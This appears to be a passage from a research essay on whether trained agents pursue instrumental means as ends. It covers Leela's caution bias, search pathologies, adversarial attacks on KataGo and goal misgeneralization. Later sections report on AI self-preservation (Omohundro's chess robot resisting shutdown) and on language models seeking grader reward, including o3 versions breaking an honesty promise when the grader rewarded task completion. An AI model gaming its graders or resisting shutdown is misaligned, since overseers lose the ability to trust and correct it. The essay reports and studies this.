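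The feature scores came from Stockfish 8, as in McGrath and colleagues' study of AlphaZero, and the 10,000 positions came from ordinary computer chess games. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Late layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

This shift could merely accompany the forgetting, so the researchers tried to reverse it. They calculated the direction v in which a change to the activations would most increase the network's preference for a feature, using ordinary positions rather than puzzles. Then they changed the activations h at one layer to

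h + α · L · v,

where v has length 1, L is the typical length of h, and α sets the strength and sign of the change. This is called *steering*. The best setting put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats, with α = −0.5 at layer 13, the second-to-last (the numbering starts at 0).

This steering recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that the normal network missed and missed 129 that the normal network solved, which raised the success rate from 88.6% to about 92.5%. Random changes of the same kind helped much less. Sandmann and colleagues also chose the setting on one half of the general puzzles and tested it on the other half. They did this 200 times, and a feature related to safety came out best every time.

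The result shows that changing the network's caution changes its answers. It is weaker evidence that caution had suppressed answers the network already had, because steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that the network had not solved at any layer. A bolder network will do better on puzzles whether or not it had already found the solutions, because they often begin with a sacrifice or a check.

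Sandmann and colleagues considered a version of this objection. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so steering might simply favour such moves, whatever their effect on safety. They found that features which distinguish these moves from others did tend to work better for steering. But the features for the opponent's threats, the player's own threats and the exposure of the opponent's king all worked better than expected from this tendency. The player's own king safety worked only slightly better than expected, and helped only in the last layers. The researchers' "safety prior" also includes a bias against sacrifices and towards quiet moves, so it is partly a preference for keeping material.

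In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the network still ranked the correct move first halfway through the last layer and dropped it only in the second half. Yet the last layer adds about 600 points to the network's rating. It raises the median probability of the correct move from 0.47 to 0.80 on the solved puzzles and lowers it from 0.26 to 0.16 on the forgotten ones. Caution presumably helps in most of Leela's training positions, and the forgotten puzzles are exceptions.

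Sandmann and colleagues can't say how the network implements the preference. They found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks too, but tested the causes in only one. Their measure of safety uses Stockfish's formulas and looks just one move ahead, and the network may evaluate safety quite differently.

### A mate in one and a distant pawn

Lin and colleagues looked more closely at individual considerations by breaking down the calculations of a newer Leela network into simpler features. In their main example, White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. Without search, the network gives this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7.

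Some of the features correspond to reasons a human player might give. The mate works because a white bishop on d3 also attacks h7, and three features carry this information to h7. Strongly suppressing them cut the probability of the mate to 0.7%. Another feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. When the researchers activated it on h7, as if a black rook defended the pawn there, the probability fell to 9.3%. Both changes make sense because the mate would fail if the bishop were missing or the rook could recapture.

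The third finding concerns White's pawn on g2, which is near White's king and seems to have nothing to do with the mate. Switching off the feature that detects this pawn raised the probability of the mate to 90.6%, and removing the pawn from the board had nearly the same effect. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gave too much weight to defense, which made it less sensitive to an immediate win.

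Their figures also allow a less dramatic reading, because most of the effect seems to come from the two rival moves looking worse once the pawn no longer shelters the king. The policy head gives each move a raw score before it produces probabilities. Switching off the pawn feature raised the mate's score, but it lowered the rivals' scores much more. If only the rivals' scores had changed, the mate's probability would still have risen from 29% to about 72%.

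Lin and colleagues also tested parts of their explanation directly. They suppressed a feature that tracks whether the queen is protected, and separately made g7 appear open to attack by a rook. These changes moved the probabilities they reported by two to four percentage points, far less than the pawn feature did. The example shows a defensive feature affecting whether the network chooses checkmate, but how it does so remains mostly unexplained. The example also covers only one position in one network, and many of the other features they extracted are hard to interpret.

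### What the value head makes of the same moves

In the forgotten puzzles, the policy head ranks another move above the winning one. Sandmann and colleagues used the value head to evaluate the position after each of these two moves. In 97.0% of the puzzles, it gave the position after the winning move a higher chance of winning. A value function that gave safety more weight than winning would tend to favour the position after the other move.

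In the remaining 3.0%, the value head favoured the position after the wrong move. Some of these cases could involve an excessive preference for safety, but an ordinary misjudgement of a difficult position would look the same.

However, the two heads don't contradict each other about the same position. Before the correct move, the value head gives the player, on average, a 21.6% chance of winning, a 42.1% chance of drawing and a 36.3% chance of losing. Its average estimate of the winning chance rises to 75.6% only after the move has been played. So the network isn't choosing safety despite a high estimate of its chance of winning. Its layers contain information about the winning line, but neither head makes full use of it.

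The low estimate makes sense if we recall that a position's value depends on who is playing. For a player with policy π, the chance of winning from position s should equal

W(s) = Σ π(m) · W(s after m),

the average of the chances after each move, weighted by how likely the player is to choose it. In the forgotten puzzles, the network gives the correct move an average probability of 16.9%, and playing it leads to a win about 76% of the time by the value head's estimate. That contributes 12.8 percentage points. The other moves bring the total to 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that the value head gives directly. The value head is making a reasonable forecast for a player who finds the right move about one time in six.

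In Leela's training games, however, search chose the moves. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles with the settings used in training. On average it put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, which received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. A player who used this search would usually find the win, so by that standard the value head's estimate before the move is too low.

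The policy head also learns to match the visit counts, so if these positions had come up in training, the updates would have pushed it strongly towards the winning move. The researchers think the positions most likely never came up. The preference for safety would then be a habit that training rewarded elsewhere and that the network carries over to positions where it does harm. They did not retrain the network on the puzzles, so they have not tested the prediction that it would lose the habit there, as AlphaZero's estimates changed after training on fortresses.

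As with material, the policy head favours safety without calculating that it will help to win. At least sometimes, it does so even when other parts of the network have calculated a line that makes caution unnecessary. This goes further than the free rook example, where the network had no information about the mate. It also fits the description of AlphaGo's policy network as an "adaptation executor", which applies patterns that worked before.

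Safety would be an end in the fullest sense if the network still chose it when its own forecasts showed that this meant giving up the win. The policy head never compares the two outcomes, because it proposes moves without first evaluating the positions they lead to. Leela's search does compare them, using the value head. With a limit of 2,048 positions, the full engine plays the correct first move in 99.1% of the forgotten puzzles.

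## Does deeper search correct a wrong value or exploit it?

With its search switched on, Leela finds the winning move in nearly all of the forgotten puzzles. The search leaves the network's weights unchanged but changes which positions the network scores, and therefore which of the network's errors affect the choice of move. Deeper search can replace a wrong estimate with a better one, but it also gives the program more positions to choose from, including more that the network overrates.

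### Replacing estimates with results

Value estimates are usually more accurate later in a line of play because fewer things can still go wrong. Exact results replace them at the end of the game.

Deeper search corrected Stockfish 14's evaluation of Plaskett's Puzzle. Besides the corrected version of the puzzle, Maharaj and colleagues gave the program the original, in which Black can escape checkmate but still loses. After 77 seconds on the original, at a reported depth of 30 half-moves, the winning knight check was not among Stockfish's five best moves. Stockfish scored its first choice at 2.84 pawns in Black's favour, which gives White a winning chance of about 16%. After 18 minutes, at depth 39, it scored the knight check at 3.99 pawns in White's favour, or about 91%. The deeper search used the same evaluation function but reached positions where the score reflected White's advantage.

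Leela never found the forced mate in the corrected version, although the researchers estimated that it had 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish, relative to what the two engines get in tournaments. Its policy head gave the winning move a probability of 7.4%, and the move received about the same share of the search. Until a line reaches the mate, its leaves show White behind in material, so early visits did little to direct more search to the move.

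### Pushing a loss over the horizon

A search that stops too soon can also cause mistakes that a player who didn't look ahead at all might avoid. Hans Berliner described the best-known case, the *horizon effect*, in his doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974). He pointed out that a program relies only on the output of its evaluation function, and that "anything that is not detectable at evaluation time does not exist" for it.

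*Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) gives an example from the thesis. Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop, and White can't save it. The program searches three half-moves ahead, then plays out captures in a quiescence search. It finds that White loses the bishop by retreating it at once, so it advances a pawn to attack a black knight. Black takes the pawn, and the bishop retreats on the third half-move, where the main search ends. Black's next pawn move would trap the bishop, but the quiescence search doesn't examine it because it isn't a capture. The program therefore counts the loss of one pawn instead of a bishop.

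On its next turn the program finds the bishop in danger again and gives up a rook for a minor piece to gain another move. It has now lost three points of material trying to save a three-point bishop that is still trapped.

An opponent could exploit this. In 1983 Friedel tested a commercial chess computer on a position in which he could take its knight but would then lose to its pawns. He moved his king away instead. The computer considered the winning king march, found that Friedel could then take the knight, and gave up a pawn to delay the loss of the knight beyond its search depth. Later it gave up a second pawn for the same reason, and the game was a draw.

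These programs could go wrong without overvaluing a bishop or a knight. The count of material at each leaf was correct, but the search selected the leaves where it was about to become wrong. Each delaying move and its reply take up two half-moves, so a deeper search reaches past a given delay, but it may then find a longer one. In practice the extra depth has helped enormously. Friedel reports that a modern engine wins another of his 1983 test positions even with a thousandth of a second per move.

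### Choosing the highest of many estimates

Selection causes errors even without a horizon. Suppose White has 20 moves that are all worth exactly 0.30, and the network's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors average zero, but the program plays the move with the highest estimate. The expected value of the largest of n such errors is

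E[largest error] = 0.1 · mₙ,

where mₙ is the expected maximum of n standard normal numbers. For n = 20, mₙ is about 1.87, so the program expects about 0.49 from a move that is worth 0.30. The excess of 0.19 would be only 0.06 with two moves to choose from, and 0.25 with a hundred.

This does no harm when all the moves are equally good. But if one of the 20 moves is 0.1 better than the rest, the program picks it only about 23% of the time.

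In a two-player search, the opponent's choices bias the score in the opposite direction, so the direction of the final error depends on who chooses last. If Black has 20 equally good replies to each of White's 20 moves, minimax takes the lowest estimate among the replies to each move, then the highest of those 20 results. With independent errors at all 400 leaves, White's final score is about 0.10 too low.

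Alpha-beta search passes one leaf's error up to the root, while Monte Carlo search averages over many leaves. If each move's score is the mean of 100 leaves with independent errors, the standard deviation of the error falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the expected overestimate from choosing the highest-scoring of 20 moves falls from 0.19 to 0.02. The real gain is smaller, because leaves that follow the same move resemble one another and the search makes most of its visits where the estimates are already high.

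Averaging also makes the score less accurate when only one line matters. Suppose Black has 20 replies to a move by White, of which 19 leave White at +0.5 and one checkmates White. Minimax scores White's move as −1. An average over equal numbers of visits to each reply scores it as +0.425, and the score falls towards −1 only as the search concentrates on the mating reply. Monte Carlo programs have long had trouble with such *shallow traps*, where the opponent has a short forced win.

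Neither method removes an error that all the leaves share. If the network overrates every position in a certain kind of fortress by 0.5, the mean of a thousand of those estimates is still 0.5 too high. This can change which move White chooses, because it makes lines that lead to the fortress look better relative to other lines. An error that affected all of White's moves equally wouldn't change the choice.

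### When looking further makes decisions worse

In the early 1980s, Don Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl studied game trees in which deeper minimax search leads to worse decisions, a phenomenon now called *lookahead pathology*. Nau demonstrated it in a simple game that Pearl had invented (*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, 1982).

The board is a grid of squares that each contain a random 1 or 0. The players take turns cutting the board in half and throwing one half away, one player cutting vertically and the other horizontally. When a single square remains, the player who moved last wins if it contains a 1. A natural evaluation function counts the remaining 1s, since more of them make that player more likely to win.

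Nau calculated how often a program would choose correctly between a winning and a losing move. He then simulated a second game with the same moves and evaluation function, but filled the board differently. He randomly assigned +1 or −1 to every branch of the game tree, and a final square contained a 1 if the branches leading to it had a positive sum. Positions close together in this tree therefore tend to be similarly strong. The table shows the share of correct choices with 14 half-moves left to play.

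| Search depth in half-moves | Pearl's game | Game with gradual changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 5 | 57.5% | 93.6% |
| 10 | 54.2% | 97.3% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, searching 12 half-moves ahead is no better than tossing a coin. Searching one half-move further gives a perfect choice, because the count then gives the exact result. The count becomes much more accurate towards the end of the game, but deeper search still makes the choice worse until it can determine the result. So the greater accuracy of later estimates isn't enough to show that a program should search deeper.

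Nau suggested that chess resembles the second game. A player who is a queen up in one position is usually still a queen up a few moves later, so a misjudged leaf rarely has neighbours that are all lost. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) calls this dependence between nearby positions the most common explanation for why real games don't show pathology. It also cites a newer finding that modelling the evaluation's errors realistically might be enough to remove the pathology.

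Experience with chess programs supports deeper search. Berliner thought that chess programs had made almost no progress between 1968 and 1973 because their basic design was near its limits, and he wanted more chess knowledge and narrower searches. In 1982, however, Nau wrote that the most successful programs searched as deeply as possible, even if that meant using a less accurate evaluation.

Even in chess, looking further ahead sometimes makes decisions worse. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found such situations in two endgames. Their work suggests that three conditions favour this pathology: many possible moves per turn, little similarity between nearby positions, and an evaluation with few distinct values.

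Monte Carlo search can have the same problem. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, studied artificial games in which every mistake by the winning side loses the game. They proved that if the exploration constant is large enough, a standard form of the search plays these games worse the more it searches, even with exact values for every leaf. Such a search keeps visiting bad moves as well as good ones. As the tree grows, the share of winning positions beyond a correct move approaches the share beyond a mistake, so the search's average values for the two moves become hard to tell apart.

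However, the required constant is far larger than the values of around 1 that programs normally use. For a search of N positions it is √(N³ / (2 log N)), or about 8,500 for a thousand positions. Nguyen and Ramanujan's experiments suggest that pathology also occurs under less extreme conditions. To see how often an inferior move in real chess is a serious mistake, they sampled positions and evaluated every move with Stockfish. In 40–50% of the positions, more than nine-tenths of the alternatives to the best move switched the advantage from one side to the other.

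The similarity between neighbouring chess positions protects a search from isolated errors, but it also means that a network that misjudges one position will probably misjudge the positions around it in the same way.

### Checking engines against themselves

For most chess positions nobody knows the true value, which makes it hard to measure how often search corrects an engine's errors. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, got around this by looking for pairs of positions that must have the same value. If an engine scores them differently, at least one of the scores is wrong. They used four checks:

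- Rotate or reflect a board that has no pawns and no castling.
- Swap the two sides, so that White has Black's position and Black has White's.
- Play a forced move, the only legal one.
- Play the move that the engine itself recommends.

They applied the checks to Leela and to Stockfish 15.1, with either its NNUE network or its hand-written evaluation. Leela searched 400 positions per evaluation. To match Leela's strength, Stockfish searched about 81,000 with NNUE and more than a million with the hand-written evaluation. The table shows how often the two scores differed by more than 0.25 on the scale from −1 to +1. The last column shows the results of repeating the test of the hand-written evaluation with the smaller search.

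| Check | Leela | Stockfish, NNUE | Stockfish, hand-written | Hand-written, 81,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 0.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 12.4% |
| Sides swapped | 0.01% | 4.7% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Forced move | 0.05% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| Recommended move | 0.2% | 5.1% | 1.6% | 4.4% |

Leela's figures aren't directly comparable with Stockfish's, because Stockfish reports a certain win as soon as its advantage is large enough, which exaggerates the differences. It is more useful to compare Stockfish's hand-written evaluation with its network. The hand-written evaluation is more consistent when the two versions are equally strong, but about as consistent or less so when they search the same amount. Fluri and colleagues take this as slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than the quality of the evaluation.

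Leela's evaluations also became more consistent with deeper search. When it scored a single position without looking ahead, 11.2% of its recommended moves changed the evaluation by more than 0.25. The figure fell to 0.5% when it searched 100 positions, 0.2% with 400 and 0.03% with 3,200. This is the best evidence that search removes errors in ordinary chess positions, but an engine that overrates a fortress by the same amount before and after a move would still pass the test.

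The remaining failures can be severe. In a position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After that move, Leela's estimate dropped to 0%, because the move let White give checkmate.

The researchers also used a genetic algorithm to find boards that Leela scored differently from their rotated copies. It started with random boards, kept those with the largest differences, and altered them over 20 generations. With Leela searching 1,600 positions, the algorithm produced differences above 0.5 in 0.2–0.5% of cases, compared with 0.05% for random sampling. An engine's average error is therefore a poor predictor of how it will do against an opponent that looks for its errors.

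### Opponents that search for errors

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such an opponent for KataGo, the Go program that plays for points as well as wins. Their *adversary* learned by AlphaZero's method, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. During search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

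The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary had more points. The researchers blocked this tactic and trained a second adversary, using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. This adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. It won 97.3% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than any human. Yet amateur players beat the adversary easily.

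For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. With more search, KataGo evaluated the decisive positions more accurately and lost less often, but the improvement was slow. The adversary still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo searched a million positions per move, and 72% of 50 when it searched ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

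A strong Go player on the team learned the method from the game records. Playing without a computer's help, he used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, and a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won again with a variation on the same attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternately trained KataGo and an adversary to beat each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from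 small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer. The table shows how well ring attacks worked against each version.

| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
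| December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

Each row uses an adversary adapted to that version or one close to it, so the rows don't measure steady progress or decline, but they do show that no defence stopped the attacks. Training against a fixed attack worked well and took little compute, but the networks did not learn a general rule about rings. Tseng and colleagues write that, for humans, the variations on the attack are subtle and no harder to defend against. AlphaZero similarly learned to recognise fortresses only when it had trained on similar ones.

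In one case, deeper search made up for a weakness that training had left. A new adversary won 81% of its games against the nine-round version when that version searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays copies of itself seldom has to defend a ring against an opponent who knows how to capture one. This also limits search, because KataGo uses its own network to predict the opponent's moves and so gives few visits to a plan that the network rates as hopeless. Similarly, a chess program that overrates an extra rook uses the same valuation to predict its opponent's moves, so it doesn't predict that the opponent will give up a rook for a fortress.

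As with fortresses, these losses could reflect either a false forecast or a preference for large groups of stones. But the program still made the error when it searched ten million positions per move, although the board contained all the information needed to correct it.

### What search can reach

Search corrects an error when it reaches positions whose scores reflect the consequences. The mate in Plaskett's Puzzle was 30 half-moves away, and Stockfish could reach it because many of the moves on the way were forced. Go has about 250 legal moves per turn, so even a search of ten million positions can't cover the more than 15 million sequences of just three moves. KataGo has to be very selective to look further, and it selects moves using the same network that misjudges the ring. Until the capture is close, the network mostly makes the same mistake in the additional positions it evaluates.

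One way to avoid this is to search until there is a proof. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) cites the attacks on KataGo as background to its work on programs that prove whether a group of stones can survive. To make this feasible, the programs try to search only the parts of the board that can affect the group. If they leave out too much, the answer may be wrong. The study analyses 83 solved problems, all local fights rather than whole games.

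In a chess fortress, the fifty-move rule may not end the game until a hundred half-moves after the last capture or pawn move, so the search usually has to rely on the network's estimate.

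## Have other trained agents pursued a means for its own sake?

A chess program's search can sometimes reveal that extra material is useless, but many trained agents have no search and simply act on a network's output. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment with such agents that comes closest to the question about material. The researchers trained agents to play simple video games and then changed the games slightly. They use the term *goal misgeneralization* when an agent keeps its skill in the changed game but pursues something other than the goal that training rewarded.

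### Keys and chests

One of the games is a maze that contains keys and chests. When the agent reaches a key, it adds the key to its inventory, which appears in the top right corner of the screen. Opening a chest uses up one key and earns the agent a reward. Collecting a key earns no reward, so keys are a means in the same sense as an extra rook.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it tried to collect the keys shown in the inventory display, and spent the rest of the episode on this instead of opening the remaining chests.

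The agent's average reward was much lower in the test mazes than in training. This is only a rough measure of hoarding, because the number of keys limits the reward in training and the number of chests limits it in the test. The paper doesn't report how often the agent hoarded. With the discount factor of 0.999 per step used in training, a completed detour that delays opening a chest by 100 steps reduces the chest's value by only about 10%.

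The training mazes gave the agent no reason to learn when to stop. Suppose a maze starts with four keys and eight chests. Each opened chest uses up one key, so after three chests there are one key and five chests left. The number of chests the agent can still open is

min(keys left, chests left),

and in training this always equals the number of keys left. An agent that counts every key as one future reward is right in every training maze. In a maze with eight keys and four chests, the same rule predicts eight rewards when only four are possible. Langosco and colleagues add that collecting keys may be easier to learn than opening chests, because it gives the agent more frequent signs of progress.

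By the usefulness test, the keys look more like an end than material does in AlphaZero's play. The rules hadn't changed, and the extra keys were visible on the screen. But the agent had never encountered a surplus, so it may not have learned that spare keys are useless. The retraining test would help settle this, but the experiment didn't include that test for keys.

### The policy and the value estimate disagree

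The agents learned by PPO, which trains an *actor* to choose actions and a *critic* to estimate the reward to come. The critic corresponds to AlphaZero's value head, but it only helps to train the actor and plays no part in choosing actions during a game.

Langosco and colleagues compared the two parts in a different game, CoinRun, where the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Running to the right had only accompanied success, like the captured pieces beside the chessboard in the single-weight model.

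The critic made a similar mistake. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a visible coin made no noticeable difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall, so an agent guided by the critic would have stopped there or come back. Instead, in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right, so the actor had learned to go right rather than to reach the spot the critic valued most.

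This limits what we can learn about value functions from the keys experiment. The actor may have hoarded keys even if the critic would have rated hoarding poorly, much as Leela's value head usually rated the winning move above the one its policy head favored. The experiment shows a policy pursuing a means too far, but it doesn't show a learned value function misleading a planner.

### Replications and remedies

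These are early results with small networks. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a later paper by another group, reproduced the CoinRun failure and found that more varied training removed it. An agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues had already found that the agent improved greatly when only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins.

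Some habits are more persistent. In another game from the same researchers, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. Agents trained with the cheese placed at varying spots in a small region around that corner still relied on its usual location. They stopped only when the region was quite large.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why a few counterexamples may not be enough to stop an agent from learning a proxy goal. Let α be the share of training levels where the proxy (here, collecting keys) and the true goal require different behaviour, and let the total reward in each level lie between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere then falls short of the best possible average reward by at most α. If training only gets within ε of that best average, and α is no larger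 than ε, it may produce this agent. For example, if one maze in a thousand has surplus keys and hoarding them cuts the reward there from 1 to 0.5, the average loss is 0.0005.

Their remedy is to choose training levels by *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. A second program searches for levels with high regret. An agent that hoards keys has high regret in mazes with surplus keys, so it keeps training on those mazes until it stops hoarding. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the best possible result under this rule is also within ε of the best average reward on any mix of the available levels.

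They tested the idea in simple grid games, including a version of keys and chests in which ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests and revealing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Across the games, training on randomly chosen levels led to goal misgeneralization. The regret-based methods were more robust but still failed in some cases. The remedy also requires designers to be able to generate the revealing levels and reward the agent correctly in them. Both are possible in chess, and Zahavy and colleagues applied a version of the remedy when they retrained AlphaZero on hand-picked fortresses.

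### Why one agent hoards and another mostly doesn't

The agent in the maze differs from the chess engines in several ways that could explain the hoarding.

| | Keys-and-chests agent | AlphaZero | Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit search | None | Monte Carlo tree search | Alpha-beta search |
| Exact score for final success during planning | No planning | Yes, where a line reaches the end of the game | Yes, and also from endgame tables |
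| Training | 100,000 mazes, all short of keys | 44 million games against itself | Hundreds of billions of positions scored by Leela |
| Did the means ever lose its use in training? | Never | Yes, whenever the side with more pieces failed to win, but rarely in fortresses | Yes, as far as Leela's scores reflect it |

The difference in the last row explains the most. The 100,000 mazes had different layouts, but taking a key never hurt the agent in any of them. In AlphaZero's self-play, the opponent could punish a greedy capture, so training kept producing games in which capturing a piece was a mistake.

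Search is a second safeguard, but it wouldn't necessarily have prevented the hoarding. A planner for the maze might look a few steps ahead and score unfinished levels by counting one future reward per key, the rule that was perfect in training. Suppose it is next to the last chest with one key in hand, and three spare keys lie elsewhere. If opening the chest ends the level, doing so gets an exact score of 1, while every sequence of moves that leaves it closed gets an estimate of 4. The planner therefore never opens the chest unless its search also reaches the end of the episode along those other sequences.

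In the maze, a wrong estimate can exceed the value of complete success. A chess program can't make this mistake, because none of its estimates can exceed the score of a win.

Ruoss and colleagues trained a chess network that plays without search. Its results suggest that good training alone can produce much of a program's playing strength, although the network's training labels came from Stockfish's searches.

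Neither the maze nor chess directly rewarded the means, so the theorem on conflating reward and value doesn't explain the hoarding. A chess program that overrates its extra pieces in an unfamiliar fortress is a closer parallel.

### The chess robot and the off switch

A chess engine's means are all on the board, but the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a machine playing chess could also adopt means outside the game. In a talk reproduced in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he said that even a chess robot could do harm if its designers weren't very careful, because it would resist being turned off.

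Omohundro (2016) argues in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play chess when it is off. This doesn't require the robot to value its own survival. Staying on is a useful means to almost any goal.

*The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), a reply from the research group Responsible Intelligent Systems, argues that it makes no sense to expect a chess program to resist being switched off. The program's goal has meaning only within the *search space*, the set of positions and moves its designers defined. More computing power lets the program examine more of that space but doesn't add an off switch to it.

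The reply is right about AlphaZero and Stockfish as players. Their search trees contain only legal moves, and no position in them represents the computer or its operator. But the reply goes too far in calling such behaviour impossible by definition. Training reinforces whatever improves results, and results also depend on the machine. In principle, a program could learn to search in a way that uses up the computer's memory, if this made the operating system close other programs and left more memory for the search. It could learn this without representing the other programs at all. This is a thought experiment, and a cap on the program's memory would prevent the behaviour.

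Omohundro's argument is about a robot that can represent being turned off and can act to prevent it. Responsible Intelligent Systems anticipates the objection that designers might extend a program's search space beyond the game. The reply that a program searches only within its game offers no protection when an agent plans in the real world. The question is then which means the agent has learned to pursue and whether it drops them when they stop being useful.

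### Language models and their graders

Language models act in a much wider range of situations than chess programs do. In reinforcement learning, an automatic *grader* scores their output, for example by running tests on a program they have written. A high score is supposed to show that the model has done what its developers want, but a model might learn to pursue high scores instead.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure it, they make two copies of a model and train each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set reverses these preferences. The difference in the copies' behaviour shows whose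 preference has more influence. They train the models on documents because a model might disbelieve preferences stated in a prompt, or recognise a test.

They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model could succeed only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
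|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions also followed the grader's preferences more on harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use in a program, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the versions' preference for one over the other changed comparatively little during training. This control makes it less likely that the later versions had just become more responsive to any documents.

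In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. The growth of reward-seeking in o3 may therefore depend on the model or on how its developers trained it.

More varied training helped with coins and might help with keys, but Højmark and colleagues doubt that it would remove reward-seeking. An agent can learn from a maze that surplus keys are useless, but the grader's approval is always useful in training because it is what training rewards. A model that predicts the grader correctly earns as much reward as one that pursues the developers' intention, and sometimes more when the grader is wrong.

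Varied training might even encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

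To see how this could happen, suppose a training run spreads 10,000 updates evenly over 10 environments. A trick that works in only one of them can gain from 1,000 updates. With 5,000 environments, it can gain from only two. A strategy that works everywhere can gain from all 10,000 in both cases. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reports that training for agents now covers about a million environments.

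*Physics of RL*, a post with an earlier toy model, also found that more varied training environments can make reward-seeking dominant even if the model rarely reasons about reward at first. Reward-seeking has this advantage only if learning in one environment carries over to others. A participant in the post's discussion points out that arithmetic generalises well without being reward-seeking, so varied training should favour useful general skills too.

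A trait can also spread without causing success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the *Price equation*, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its standard form, the part of the equation that describes selection is

change in a trait's average = covariance(trait, reward) / average reward.

Suppose half of a model's answers show a certain habit, and 60% of those answers succeed, compared with 40% of the others. The covariance between the habit and reward is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so one round of selection raises the habit's share from 50% to 60%. The calculation is the same whether the habit helped produce good answers or merely accompanied them. In an experiment with maths problems, a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its later change, though the size of the change varied.

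### Agents without a separate value function

The comparison with chess is limited in several ways. Researchers can read the value that a chess program's value head gives a position with an extra rook and check it against the true result. A language model in use normally has no such output. Its training may not involve a value function either, since GRPO, a common method, compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above their average.

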